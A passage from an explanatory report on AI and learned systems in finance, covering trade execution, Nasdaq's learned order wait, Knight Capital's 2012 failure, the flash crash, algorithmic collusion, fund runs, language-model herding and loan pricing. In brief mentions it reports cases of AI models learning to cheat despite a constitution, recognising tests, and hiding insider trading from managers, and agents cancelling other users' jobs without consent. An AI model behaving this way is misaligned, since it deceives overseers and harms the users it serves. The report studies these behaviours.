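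The agents also ignored changes in risk. Their median position was five times the money they had staked on it, in both calm and volatile markets. The platform forcibly closed positions when losses had nearly used up the stake, which happened to 0.7% of positions in the calmest sixth of cases and 4.3% in the most volatile sixth. The operators tried making agents calculate, before each trade, how far the price could move before a forced closure. Agents did the calculation in 45% of trades but still took positions of the same size. Barton and colleagues concluded that the remedy has to act on the order itself, which supports using a hard limit.

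### Carrying out a large order

Deciding how to sell is a narrower problem than deciding what to own, and reinforcement learning suits it better. A large sale pushes the price down because it uses up the best bids, and the remaining shares go to buyers who offer less. If this impact costs 0.000001 dollars times the square of the number of shares sold at once, selling 100,000 shares together costs 0.000001 × 100,000² = 10,000 dollars. Five sales of 20,000 shares would cost 400 dollars each, or 2,000 dollars in total, provided the market recovers between them.

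To make this saving, the seller holds some of the shares for longer, and their price may fall for unrelated reasons. Suppose the price moves at random between one sale and the next, with a standard deviation of 5 cents. The seller holds 80,000 shares after the first of the five sales, then 60,000, 40,000 and 20,000 after the next three. The variance of the proceeds is 0.05² × (80,000² + 60,000² + 40,000² + 20,000²), or 30 million, so the standard deviation is about $5,477. How much this uncertainty matters is a human judgement. A seller who counts each unit of variance as a cost of $0.0001 adds a risk charge of $3,000.

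| Number of equal sales | Impact cost | Standard deviation of proceeds | Charge for risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | $0 | $0 | $10,000 |
| 2 | $5,000 | $2,500 | $625 | $5,625 |
| 4 | $2,500 | $4,677 | $2,188 | $4,688 |
| 5 | $2,000 | $5,477 | $3,000 | $5,000 |
| 10 | $1,000 | $8,441 | $7,125 | $8,125 |

If the sales are equal, four is best for this seller, and a seller less worried about risk would use more. Unequal sales of 35,000, 25,000, 18,000, 13,000 and 9,000 shares, in that order, bring the total down further, to about $4,022, because the seller gets rid of more risk early.

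If the impact formula were exact, a short calculation would give the best schedule and nobody would need a learned system. In real markets, the impact of a sale changes from minute to minute. A learned system therefore observes a *state*, which includes the shares left to sell, the time left, the spread (the gap between the best buying and selling prices) and the depth (how many shares other traders are offering to buy or sell at each price). Its *action* is the size and price of the next order. A low price sells at once, while a higher one brings in more money but may find no buyer. If it sells *x* shares at price *p*, the *reward* is

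*x*(*p* − *b*) − λσ²*q*²,

where *b* is a benchmark price, *q* is the number of shares still unsold, σ is the standard deviation of the price before the next sale, and λ is the seller's charge for risk (0.0001 in the example).

The spread might suddenly widen and buyers withdraw when the system has 40,000 shares left to sell and ten minutes to sell them. Selling 20,000 immediately would bring a poor price, but waiting would add to the risk charge and leave less time. The system has used many earlier episodes, real or simulated, to estimate the total reward that tends to follow each choice in similar conditions, and it takes the choice with the highest estimate.

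The benchmark is a proxy, and a bad one can hide the cost the system is supposed to reduce. If *b* is the price when the order arrived, the reward reflects the seller's full effect on the price, but if *b* is the average price of the day's trades, the seller's own trades lower the benchmark. If nobody else sells that day, the seller's average price equals the benchmark, so the impact appears to be zero however far the price fell.

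Training data is another difficulty because past prices show how the market moved without the system's orders. Yuriy Nevmyvaka, Yi Feng and Michael Kearns ran an early large experiment of this kind in 2006, using a year and a half of Nasdaq order data. They assumed that the system's own orders hardly affected later conditions. That assumption is reasonable for small orders but least reliable for large ones, where good execution saves the most.

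### Nasdaq's learned waiting time

The Nasdaq stock exchange uses reinforcement learning for one small part of execution. Its Midpoint Extended Life Order, or M-ELO, is a hidden order to trade halfway between the best buying and selling prices after a short wait. The wait protects patient investors from faster traders who act just before the price changes. Nasdaq set the wait at half a second when it introduced the order in 2018 and cut it to 10 milliseconds in 2020. A shorter wait lets more orders trade but gives less protection when prices are unstable.

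Nasdaq then asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets, to let a learned system set the wait. According to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 2 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2023), the system takes in 142 measurements for each company's shares every 30 seconds, then either keeps the wait as it is or lengthens or shortens it by 0.25 or 0.5 milliseconds. Its objective combines a high fill rate (the share of orders that trade) with low mark-outs (how far the price moves after a trade).

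Nasdaq trained the system in a simulation of trading from early 2022. Fill rates in the simulation were 20.3% higher than with the fixed wait, and mark-outs were 11.4% lower. (Nasdaq also advertised a combined improvement of 31.7%, which is the sum of the two and has no clear meaning.)

In normal conditions, the system can set the wait only between 0.25 and 2.5 milliseconds. If a share's price has swung unusually widely in the past three seconds, a fixed rule overrides the system and sets the wait to 12 milliseconds for at least three-quarters of a second. The wait also goes to 12 milliseconds if the system fails to send a signal.

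R.T. Leuchtkafer, who sent the SEC four letters about the plan, objected that an exchange has to handle orders by fixed methods. After a retraining, this system could treat the same order differently in identical market conditions, which he considered the kind of discretion a broker exercises. The SEC conceded that the model's full details were "not readily intelligible" and that nobody could precisely predict a particular wait. It still approved the order type in September 2023, reasoning that Nasdaq had disclosed the model's inputs, goals and limits, and that the model would follow a preset procedure between retrainings.

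The SEC thus approved a range of behaviour within which the model may change. Nasdaq can retrain the system every week and change the weight of each input without asking, but it needs new approval to change the inputs, the permitted range or the size of the steps. It has promised to use a retrained version only if that version scores better than the old one, to warn traders when it expects fill rates or mark-outs to change by 10% or more, and to keep every version for inspection.

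The risk was small from the start because M-ELO trades made up only about 0.12% of the value of US share trading in July 2023, no investor has to use them, and the learned system can at worst choose a wait that is slightly too long or too short. Basar (2024), in *Nasdaq Finalizes Rollout of AI Order Type*, reports that Nasdaq finished introducing the system in the second quarter of 2024 and that its chief executive announced a 20% improvement in fill rates. Basar gives no figure for mark-outs. Shorter waits would raise fill rates even if they weakened investors' protection, so the 20% figure measures only half of the system's objective.

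### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million because of a fault in conventional software. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to the firm's order router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges.

The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg sent out small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when the order was complete. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace the function and reused the setting that had switched Power Peg on. A technician then failed to copy the new code to one of the router's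 eight servers.

When the market opened on 1 August, the setting started the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. Within about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 companies. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares short (without owning them). While looking for the cause, its staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and this started Power Peg on those servers too.

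Knight had no check that compared the orders leaving the router with the orders entering it. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to any control that could stop orders. Knight's main monitoring tool relied on a person to notice trouble, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails citing the error "Power Peg disabled", but staff did not generally read such messages. Knight also had no written procedure for a second technician to review the installation, or for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system.

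Knight had a warning in October 2011, when one of its quoting systems used leftover test data to set prices and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. It later agreed to pay $12 million over the 2012 failure, according to *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a note by the law firm WilmerHale.

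Edge's *A Crisis of Control* calls the episode a preview of the dangers of autonomous software and blames a bug in a new trading program. But the new code worked on every server that had it, and the old code did what it was programmed to do. The router did not use machine learning and had no objective to maximise, so the case provides no evidence about whether learned systems acquire wrong goals.

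It does show how little time people may have to correct any automated trader. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute while the fault lasted. Some of the missing checks would help less with a learned system. Comparing incoming orders with outgoing ones catches duplicates, but a learned system that misjudges the market sends orders that look normal. A cap on its positions or losses may be the only check that stops it.

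### Rules for a single firm's system

US and EU rules require limits of this kind whether or not a system is learned. The main US rule, Rule 15c3-5, dates from 2010, so Knight was already subject to it. The EU's requirements come from its MiFID II directive and a 2017 regulation on algorithmic trading, and have applied since January 2018.

| Safeguard | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
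| Caps before an order leaves | Brokers must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, have an erroneous price or size, or look like duplicates | Firms must cap the price, value and volume of orders and the number of messages |
| Testing | Rule 15c3-5 prescribes no particular test of a trading system | Firms must test a system before using it and before any substantial update, away from the live market |
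| Kill switch | Rule 15c3-5 does not mention one | Firms must be able to cancel all their outstanding orders immediately |
| Review | Brokers must review their controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify them | Firms must assess and validate their systems every year |

The US rule leaves more to the firm's judgement, but it covers more than it appears to. The SEC found that Knight had broken the rule partly because its staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. The EU regulation also requires a limit on how many times a system can repeat a strategy before it switches off until a designated employee restarts it. A sensible limit would have stopped Power Peg early.

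Neither set of rules was written for continual learning. An EU firm that retrains a system every week has to decide whether each new version is a "substantial update" that needs full testing. Nasdaq's arrangement with the SEC is one possible answer, because it fixes in advance what retraining may change. Breeden said in June 2026 that existing frameworks were not designed for autonomous agents and might need more sophisticated rules on accountability.

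### Hall's proposals of 2024

In May 2024, Hall considered what else firms would have to do if neural networks selected and executed trades themselves, though he stressed that he was not yet seeing this. He imagined two such systems, "Val" and "Flo". Val estimates what an asset is worth and trades when the price differs. Hall worried that a tiny change in its inputs might flip it from buying to selling, much as an invisible change to a photograph had made a neural network label a panda as a gibbon. Flo predicts what other traders will do. It might learn to make a shock worse because it makes the most money in turmoil.

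Hall proposed that firms train such systems extensively, including on inputs designed to fool them, and test them in simulated markets alongside other learning systems. He wanted tight limits on risk and losses, and a person with a kill switch. He also wanted stress tests to check for hidden objectives, such as a preference for instability, as well as whether a firm would survive a crisis. Firms would repeat these tests because a system can change as it learns. He said that if a system behaved differently from the simplified explanation of it, the manager who had chosen to use it would be responsible.

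His most novel suggestion was to train trading systems on the regulators' rule book, the way the AI company Anthropic had trained a language model to follow a written "constitution". The manager would have to keep reinforcing the rules so that the system did not forget them, and testers would have to check that it valued compliance itself and was not just trying to avoid getting caught.

The limits and the kill switch were the safest part of the plan, and EU firms already had similar duties. Later evidence weakens the case for the rule book. Khursheed and colleagues' models learned to cheat despite their constitution when later training rewarded cheating. A trading system rewarded for profit could face the same pressure. Hall's check for sincere compliance is also hard to carry out because some models appear to recognise tests. One model in a simulated trading firm had already traded on inside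 information and hidden it from its managers. In June 2026 Breeden still listed building public policy goals into agents' objectives as something for central banks to explore.

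## When many trading systems act at once

Limits on one firm's algorithm catch that firm's mistakes, but they do much less when every system works as its owner intended and the combined result is one that no owner wanted. The best-documented case of this dates from before learned systems were common in trading.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

US share prices had already been falling for hours on 6 May 2010 when, at 2.32 p.m., an investment firm began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures that track the S&P 500 share index, and the firm was selling them to protect its shareholdings against a further fall. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the report by the CFTC and SEC, which regulate US futures and share markets, gave this sale a central part in what followed.

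The firm's program was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time", according to a passage of the official report that LSE quotes. The sale took about 20 minutes. The firm's earlier sale of the same size had taken more than five hours because it took price and time into account.

Trading volume was a poor proxy for the number of willing buyers. Suppose investors buy 10,000 contracts in one minute, so the program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders then pass contracts among themselves until the volume reaches 50,000, the program sells 4,500, even though no more investors want to buy. Something similar happened that afternoon. High-frequency traders, whose computers trade within fractions of a second, absorbed the first sales and then began selling to one another. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash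 crash, say regulators*, they traded over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, about 49% of the total, but their holdings grew by only about 200. Meanwhile, other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the share market.

Mother Jones (2010) quotes the official finding that the E-Mini's price fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. At 2.45 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Preliminary slides from the SEC (2010) place the start of the rebound at that pause, and by about 3 p.m. most prices had recovered.

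The seller, Waddell & Reed, rejected the blame in a statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, saying that its 75,000 contracts were only about 1% of the 5.7 million traded that day. That comparison is weak, because the sale was concentrated in a few minutes when buyers were scarce. But Euromoney's *Securities trading* reports that several market participants also doubted that the sale caused the crash, and the market was already under stress when the sale began. Whatever the trigger, nobody had given any of these programs the goal of causing a crash. One was selling a fixed share of volume, others were limiting how many contracts they held, and others were closing a gap between two prices.

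### How Q-learning works

Those programs mostly followed written rules. To find out what learned traders might do to one another, economists often simulate them with *Q-learning*, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. The system keeps a table of estimates. Each entry, *Q*(*s*, *a*), is the total reward it expects from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each action it updates one entry:

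new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − α) × old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α × [*r* + γ × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

*r* is the reward it has just received, *s*′ is the situation it is now in, and max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the highest estimate for any action available there. As before, γ makes later rewards count for less. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the estimate. If the old estimate and the best next estimate are both 10, the reward is 4, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.9, the new estimate is (1 − 0.1) × 10 + 0.1 × (4 + 0.9 × 10) = 10.3.

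The system usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Sometimes it explores by choosing at random, and designers normally make it explore less as training goes on. It updates only the estimate for the action it took, so a wrong estimate of an action it has stopped taking can stay wrong forever.

### Extra profit without an agreement

Suppose two traders know that a share selling for $10 is worth $13. The price rises by $1 for every 1,000 shares they buy in total, and both pay the final price.

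| What the two traders buy | Final price | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 shares each | $12.00 | $1,000 each |
| 750 shares each | $11.50 | $1,125 each |
| 750 and 1,125 shares | $11.88 | $844 and $1,266 |

The first row is the competitive result, since neither trader can gain by changing only its own order. Both earn more if both hold back, but then either can gain $141 by buying more. The chance of that gain normally breaks up such arrangements. When the traders do hold back, anyone who sells to them gets a lower price, and other investors learn less from the price about what the share is worth.

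Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether Q-learning systems would trade cautiously without being told to. In their simulated market, the systems act as speculators who know an asset's value. "Noise" traders place random orders, another group of investors buys more when the price is low without considering what the asset is worth, and a market maker sets the price. The speculators can't communicate or see one another's current orders. They still learned, in two different ways, to trade cautiously, and they earned more than competition would allow.

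One route relies on punishment, in which the systems trade cautiously while the price stays near its usual level and aggressively after it moves too far. In the table's terms, a trader that buys 1,125 shares gains $141 once, but loses $250 if the other then buys 1,000 shares in each of the next two rounds. This works only where there is little noise trading, because otherwise a large price move doesn't show that anyone has traded too aggressively. The price also must not follow the asset's value too closely.

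The other route is a learning error. Aggressive trading brings more variable profits, because random orders sometimes move the price against a large position. After a bad run, the system lowers its estimate of the profit from aggressive trading and stops trying it. A lucky run has no such lasting effect, because the system keeps trading aggressively and later results correct the estimate. All the systems end up trading too cautiously, which happens to raise their joint profit. More noise strengthens this route and weakens the first.

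The size of the gain depends on the simulation's settings. When the gain comes from learning errors, it grows as the systems give recent results more weight. Dou and colleagues describe their study as qualitative and a proof of concept, so it doesn't estimate what real investors lose. All the simulated speculators use the same algorithm with the same settings, which helps collusion but isn't strictly necessary for it. Dou and colleagues argue that firms would avoid upgrading to better algorithms because rivals would follow and everyone's profits would shrink. But the first firm to upgrade would gain until the others caught up, and trading firms have long paid for such temporary advantages.

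In *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the financial commentator Aaron Brown (2025) objected to calling this behaviour collusion. He counted 322 uses of "collusion" and its variants in a paper whose abstract rules out any "agreement, communication, or intent", and asked how there can be a secret agreement without an agreement. His objection is strong as a point about law, because the main US statute against cartels requires an agreement, and similar behaviour alone does not prove one. But economists use "tacit collusion" more loosely, to describe firms sustaining profits above the competitive level without communicating.

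The objection that informed traders always hold back a little is weaker, because the competitive row of the table already includes that ordinary caution. Traders who ignored their effect on the price would together buy 3,000 shares and push it to $13. The extra profit comes from holding back more than competitive traders do.

A supervisor could test for something close to an agreement by making one system trade aggressively for a round and watching the others. On the punishment route the others would retaliate, and the threat of retaliation has much the same effect as an agreement, but on the learning-error route they would have no learned punishment to apply. Brown's objection fits the second case well because the systems have just learned badly, though the investors on the other side of the trades still lose money.

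### Leaving after a rare loss

The same learning error can also hurt the systems that make it. Suppose a Q-learning investor repeatedly chooses whether to stay in a fund or leave it for a period. Staying pays 1.10 nine times in ten and otherwise nothing, for an average of 0.99. Leaving always pays 0.95. The learning rate is 0.1, and the update has no term for future rewards because no choice affects later ones.

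If the investor's estimate for staying is correct, at 0.99, one loss cuts it to 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.891, which is below 0.95, so the investor leaves. If it no longer explores, it gets no more payments from staying, so its estimate never recovers and it never returns. Nine good periods in a row at the start would raise the estimate enough to keep it above 0.95 after one loss, but the chance of that is only 39%. Two losses in a row make any such investor leave, however good its earlier record. An investor that still tried staying once every hundred periods would need four successes, or about 400 periods, before it went back to staying.

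Psychologists and economists call this the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's remark about a cat that gets burned once and then avoids cold stoves too. It matters for markets because investors in the same fund suffer the loss at the same moment, so they can all leave together without observing one another.

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper of May 2026, found this effect in a simulated fund with 50 investors, 30 of whom could withdraw. An investor who withdraws gets 1. To pay it, the fund has to sell 1.25 of assets, which hurts those who stay. If *W* investors leave, each of the others gets

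2θ × (50 − 1.25*W*) / (50 − *W*),

where θ is the fund's strength, between 0 and 1. At a strength of 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody leaves, exactly 1 if 20 leave, and about 0.79 if 29 do. Leaving is best below a strength of 0.5 whatever the others do, and staying is best above about 0.77. In between, the right choice depends on everyone else.

When the payments were certain, the Q-learning investors coordinated well, all leaving below a strength of about 0.56 and all staying above it. The researchers then changed the fund so that it paid out with probability θ and otherwise paid nothing to those who stayed, keeping the average payment the same. The investors then kept withdrawing up to a strength of roughly 0.85, where staying pays 1.7 on average if everybody stays, and more than 1 even if all the others leave. When investors who stayed got back 0.75 after a default instead of nothing, again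 with the same average payment, the strength at which they switched from leaving to staying fell by about 20 percentage points. A slower learning rate only delayed the withdrawals.

This result depends on how the systems learn. Each trained for 500,000 rounds and explored less over time. With constant exploration, its estimates would have reflected the average better. The researchers consider constant exploration unrealistic because it costs money, but a firm could instead correct the estimates with its own calculations. The experiment therefore shows a risk of one kind of learning, but doesn't predict how often funds would fail.

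Thirty copies of DeepSeek's R1, a language model, behaved differently. The possibility of default hardly changed their choices, because they calculated average payments. But when the right choice depended on what the others did, copies given identical instructions chose differently. Some assumed that everybody would choose the outcome best for the group and stayed, while others prepared for the worst and withdrew. Removing the financial wording from the instructions reduced withdrawals.

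When each copy instead received its own slightly inaccurate reading of the fund's strength, the copies reasoned alike and withdrew about as often as theory predicts. They seem less prone to runs than the Q-learning investors, but the comparison isn't quite equal because the language models made each decision from scratch and never experienced a loss. The experiment therefore doesn't show how they would behave after one.

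### Whether language models follow the crowd

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) compared language models with people, using an experiment that other researchers had run on 32 finance professionals in London. Eight traders take turns trading an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each trader sees the earlier trades and gets a private signal about the asset's value that is right 70% of the time. A trader who ignores the signal and copies the majority is herding.

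Four models from 2024 or 2025 followed their own signals in 61% of decisions in one version of the experiment and 97% in another, compared with 46% and 51% for the professionals. "Cascades", in which a trader makes the same trade whatever the signal, made up 0% to 9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the professionals'. In cascades, the models usually traded against the crowd.

This independence was partly a mistake. One model bought at a price of about 15.5 despite a bad signal because it calculated that a 30% chance of 100 was worth 30. It did not account for the four earlier sales that had pushed the price down, each of which was evidence that the asset was worthless. In the second version, Hansen and Lee also told the models when copying others would be profitable. The models then herded in 47% of decisions, and their average earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's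 currency. A firm that tunes a model for profit might reintroduce the herding that the untuned model avoided.

The models also made errors that many copies could make at once. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision wrong when red stood for good news and green for bad, although the instructions explained the colours. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reports that no experiment has tested whether herding increases when markets are under stress.

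Giving every trader a private signal also removes one of the most likely causes of herding, that of everyone reading the same thing. A clearer test of herding comes from a traffic experiment in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 GPT agents choose between roads and added one sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip. The agents crowded onto one road and the average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on that road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. Agents from two other model families shifted the same way, but less completely. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the people increasingly took the emptier road and averaged 44 minutes, compared with 80 for the agents.

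Giving agents different information can prevent such crowding. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents had to divide their requests between two services. Two of the models completed markedly more jobs when each agent received its own number than when all nine received the same one, though they chose each service about equally often in both cases. Markets face a similar danger when many firms use the same model and the same news feed. But variety doesn't make a market predictable. *Machine Spirits* (2026), which simulated asset markets with language-model traders, concluded that it is hard to know whether a bubble will arise.

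### When each user has a separate agent

Coordination can also fail when the agents can talk to each other and their users would accept a compromise. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent that served every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The 77 scenarios involved a shared computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a queue of software changes, and group orders and bookings, but no financial markets.

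The teams did worse overall in all four settings. In the computing-budget setting, a single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible result, while teams achieved 30% even though their agents could exchange messages. Participation was also much lower in large teams. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Some other models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent, four to seven times per run on average. These takeovers usually accompanied higher group scores, so a high score can hide bad treatment of individual users.

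In group orders and bookings, agents nearly always sent their user's special request to the agent that placed the order. But that agent had the message in view when it committed to the order in only 47% to 67% of cases. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a check that blocked any order until the agent had read its messages. Claude Opus 5 teams then honoured the request in 73% of cases, compared with 46% when rerun without the check.

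A team leader with the right instructions helped in some settings, and could beat the single agent. Markets can't adopt that remedy easily, because a single agent that directed every trader's orders would be a cartel. The check on unread messages has a closer equivalent in markets, since an exchange can impose conditions on all orders without taking over any trader's goals.

### Stopping a whole market

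Most of these experiments describe a market that does not exist yet. The Bank of England believes that use of AI in systemically important functions is still limited, though firms may use it widely for other functions. A survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, cited by Euronext, found that 52% of finance firms were already using agentic AI. Breeden warned in June 2026 that trading firms' preference for lower-risk uses could change quickly.

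The most established remedy is the circuit breaker. The five-second pause in 2010 suggests that even a very short halt can help when the problem is a temporary lack of buyers. It stopped fast traders from exchanging contracts with each other and gave others time to notice that prices were low. The market-wide circuit breakers were set too loosely, and Benzinga's *SEC Report* quotes the official finding that none of them operated that day. The US has since lowered the first threshold to a 7% fall in the S&P 500, which stops share trading for 15 minutes if it happens before 3.25 p.m. The index was down 8.6% at its lowest point that day, on the SEC's preliminary figures, so today's rule would have halted the market.

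Trading pauses can do harm when each firm sets its own. A firm that stops trading in a crisis protects itself but also withdraws its offers to buy. If many firms have similar limits, a price fall that triggers one limit may trigger most of them, leaving the next seller with no buyers. A market-wide halt avoids this because it stops buyers and sellers together.

Breeden raised the market-wide kill switch as something to explore and did not set out a design. If it stopped only AI systems, the authorities would need to know which orders came from them, and the switch would remove those systems' buy orders as well as their sell orders. If a person had to decide when to use it, the decision could easily come too late, since the worst of the 2010 fall took less than five minutes. An automatic switch would need a measured threshold, which would make it much like a circuit breaker.

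Halts also don't change what the systems have learned. After a 15-minute halt, the investor in the hot stove example would still have an estimate of 0.891 and would still leave. Traders that quietly earn too much may never cross a price threshold. To address these problems, supervisors need to know which kinds of system firms use and how those systems behave together. Anand and colleagues therefore recommend that firms report the type of AI they use and how they trained it. They also recommend safeguards that work for any type of AI.

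In Project Logos, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, are trying to study that joint behaviour before it reaches real markets. They observe language-model agents in a simulated financial market to learn which design features lead to herding. Breeden said that such work could also test whether markets with AI agents are resilient and whether guardrails help. Earlier results changed with one sentence, the colour of a signal or the financial wording of a prompt, so the project will probably have to vary many such details before its findings can support a rule. It would also have to include stressed markets and agents that have already lost money.

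## Setting loan and deposit rates

A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, while a trading firm finds out within minutes what an order earned. To set a loan's interest rate, the lender predicts how likely the applicant is to default (fail to repay), estimates how many applicants will turn the loan down as the rate rises, and then chooses a rate. Afterwards it explains its decision to any applicant it refuses and checks how its decisions turned out.

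Learned models can do part of each step. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), some British lenders used them to pre-screen customers, score applications, set prices and estimate how much to put aside for losses. Across the industry, though, AI in credit risk management was still in its infancy. People usually approve the models and the limits, and the work typically divides like this:

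| Step | What a model can learn | What people usually still approve |
|---|---|---|
| Predict behaviour | How likely a borrower is to default, or a saver to withdraw | The model, before its first use and after major changes |
| Estimate demand | How many borrowers accept a loan, or how much savers deposit, at each rate | The range of rates to try |
| Choose the rate | The most profitable rate for each group | For loans, the limits on rates and volumes; for deposits, the published rate |
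| Explain a refusal | Which facts about the applicant raised the predicted risk most | The wording of the reasons, and appeals |
| Check outcomes | Early signs of unusual losses or withdrawals | Whether to change or withdraw the model |

Software can approve and price a small personal loan without human review, while an underwriter typically decides large or borderline cases. Deposit rates are usually the same for everyone with a given type of account, so a committee can approve each change.

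### Predicting default and demand

The Bank of England describes the gradient-boosted decision tree as an established technique. A decision tree sorts applicants by questions such as whether they missed a payment last year. Gradient boosting builds hundreds of small trees in sequence and fits each one to the errors left by the earlier ones.

A lender learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. If it has always refused applicants with short credit histories, it can't tell from its records how many would have repaid. It can estimate this by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, but some of these loans will lose money.

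Estimating demand is difficult because lenders did not set past rates at random. Suppose that 50% of ordinary applicants accept a loan at 8% and only 20% accept it at 12%. Among applicants with few alternatives, 30% accept at 12%. A lender that has offered 8% to the ordinary applicants and 12% to the others will see 50% take-up at the lower rate and 30% at the higher one. It will conclude that raising the rate by four points loses 20 of every 100 applicants, when among ordinary applicants it loses 30. Offering different rates at random to similar people avoids this mistake.

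### Choosing the rate

For a one-year loan, the expected profit per pound offered is

take-up × [(1 − *d*) × *r* − *d* × *L* − *f*],

where *r* is the interest rate, *d* is the probability of default, *L* is the share of the loan that the lender loses in a default, and *f* is the cost of funding. Suppose that 4% of borrowers default, the lender loses 60% of the loan when they do, and funding costs 3%. At a rate of 10%, each pound lent earns 0.96 × 10 − 0.04 × 60 − 3 = 4.2 pence. If 35% of applicants accept, each pound offered earns 0.35 × 4.2 = 1.47 pence.

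| Rate | Profit per pound lent | Take-up, ordinary borrowers | Profit per pound offered | Take-up, borrowers with few alternatives | Profit per pound offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 2.28p | 50% | 1.14p | | |
| 10% | 4.20p | 35% | 1.47p | 38% | 1.60p |
| 12% | 6.12p | 20% | 1.22p | 30% | 1.84p |

The system offers ordinary borrowers 10%. It offers 12% to those with few alternatives, although they are no likelier to default. Moving them from 10% to 12% brings in an extra 0.58 pence from the people who still borrow and loses 0.34 pence from those who don't. (At 8%, more than 80% of them would have to accept before the lender earned as much.)

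This calculation assumes that the rate does not affect the risk. But higher repayments can push some borrowers into default, and a high rate can put off careful borrowers more than desperate ones. If charging 12% raised default among the second group from 4% to just over 5.1%, the advantage of the higher rate would disappear. A system that predicts default first and then chooses the rate can miss these effects.

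### Whether charging 12% is obedience or failure

The system followed its instructions if the lender asked for the highest expected profit, but it failed if the lender's managers meant rates to reflect risk, because risk explains none of the difference between 10% and 12%. Managers won't see that failure in profit reports, since profit rose. The borrowers never gave the system a goal, so it can be subordinate to the lender while serving borrowers badly. Calling the result a machine's error would shift responsibility away from whoever chose the objective.

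A lender that wants to price by risk alone can add a hard rule that equally risky borrowers get the same rate. If the two groups are the same size, the most profitable single rate is 10%, and the rule cuts the lender's profit from 1.65 to 1.53 pence per pound offered. But if borrowers with few alternatives make up more than about 51% of applicants, 12% becomes more profitable and everyone pays it, so the rule doesn't guarantee a low price.

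The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces $694 Million Multistate Settlement With Subprime Auto Lender* (2026) describes how Credit Acceptance, which makes car loans to people with poor or short credit histories, gave each loan a score predicting what percentage it would collect from all sources. The attorneys general of 41 states alleged that the company made loans it knew or should have known customers could not afford. In some cases, it predicted that it would not recover even the principal. Federal and New York authorities alleged in a 2023 complaint that the company expected to collect less than the amount financed on about 40% of its loans.

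A lender can profit from such a loan if it pays the car dealer less than the buyer owes. Suppose the buyer owes $10,000, the lender paid the dealer $7,000, and the lender expects to collect $9,000. It would then expect to make $2,000 before its costs, even if the buyer loses the car. According to the states, the score predicted how much the company would collect, which is what the company wanted to know. That would be true whether the score came from a learned model or written rules.

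Credit Acceptance (2026) settled without admitting fault and said that the terms did not fundamentally alter its business model. But one term requires the company, for five years, to cancel 95% of the debt on certain risky loans that fail quickly. This lowers the value of such loans to the company and, in effect, adds a penalty to the objective.

### Paying savers

On deposits, the bank pays the interest, so it profits from customers who don't react to a low rate. Suppose it can earn 4% on savers' money. Inattentive savers leave 90% of their balances in place at a rate of 1% and 98% at 3%. The bank earns 0.90 × 3 = 2.70 pence per pound of original balances at the low rate and 0.98 × 1 = 0.98 pence at the high one. Attentive savers leave only 20% at the low rate but 95% at the high one, so the bank earns 0.60 and 0.95 pence respectively. A system that can set a separate rate for each group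 would pay inattentive savers 1% and attentive savers 3%. A bank can get much the same result without individual rates by opening a new account with a better rate and leaving existing customers in the old one.

There is far less public evidence on learned deposit pricing than on lending. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), the review for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, estimates that low-interest accounts in the UK hold £300 billion, and found that one in five UK adults were open to letting AI make financial decisions for them. If enough savers had agents that moved their money to the best rate, inattentive savers would behave like attentive ones. In the example, the bank's best profit on their money would fall from 2.70 to 0.95 pence. Mills warns that such continuous movement of money could, in theory, change pricing and products in the savings market.

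### Explaining a refusal

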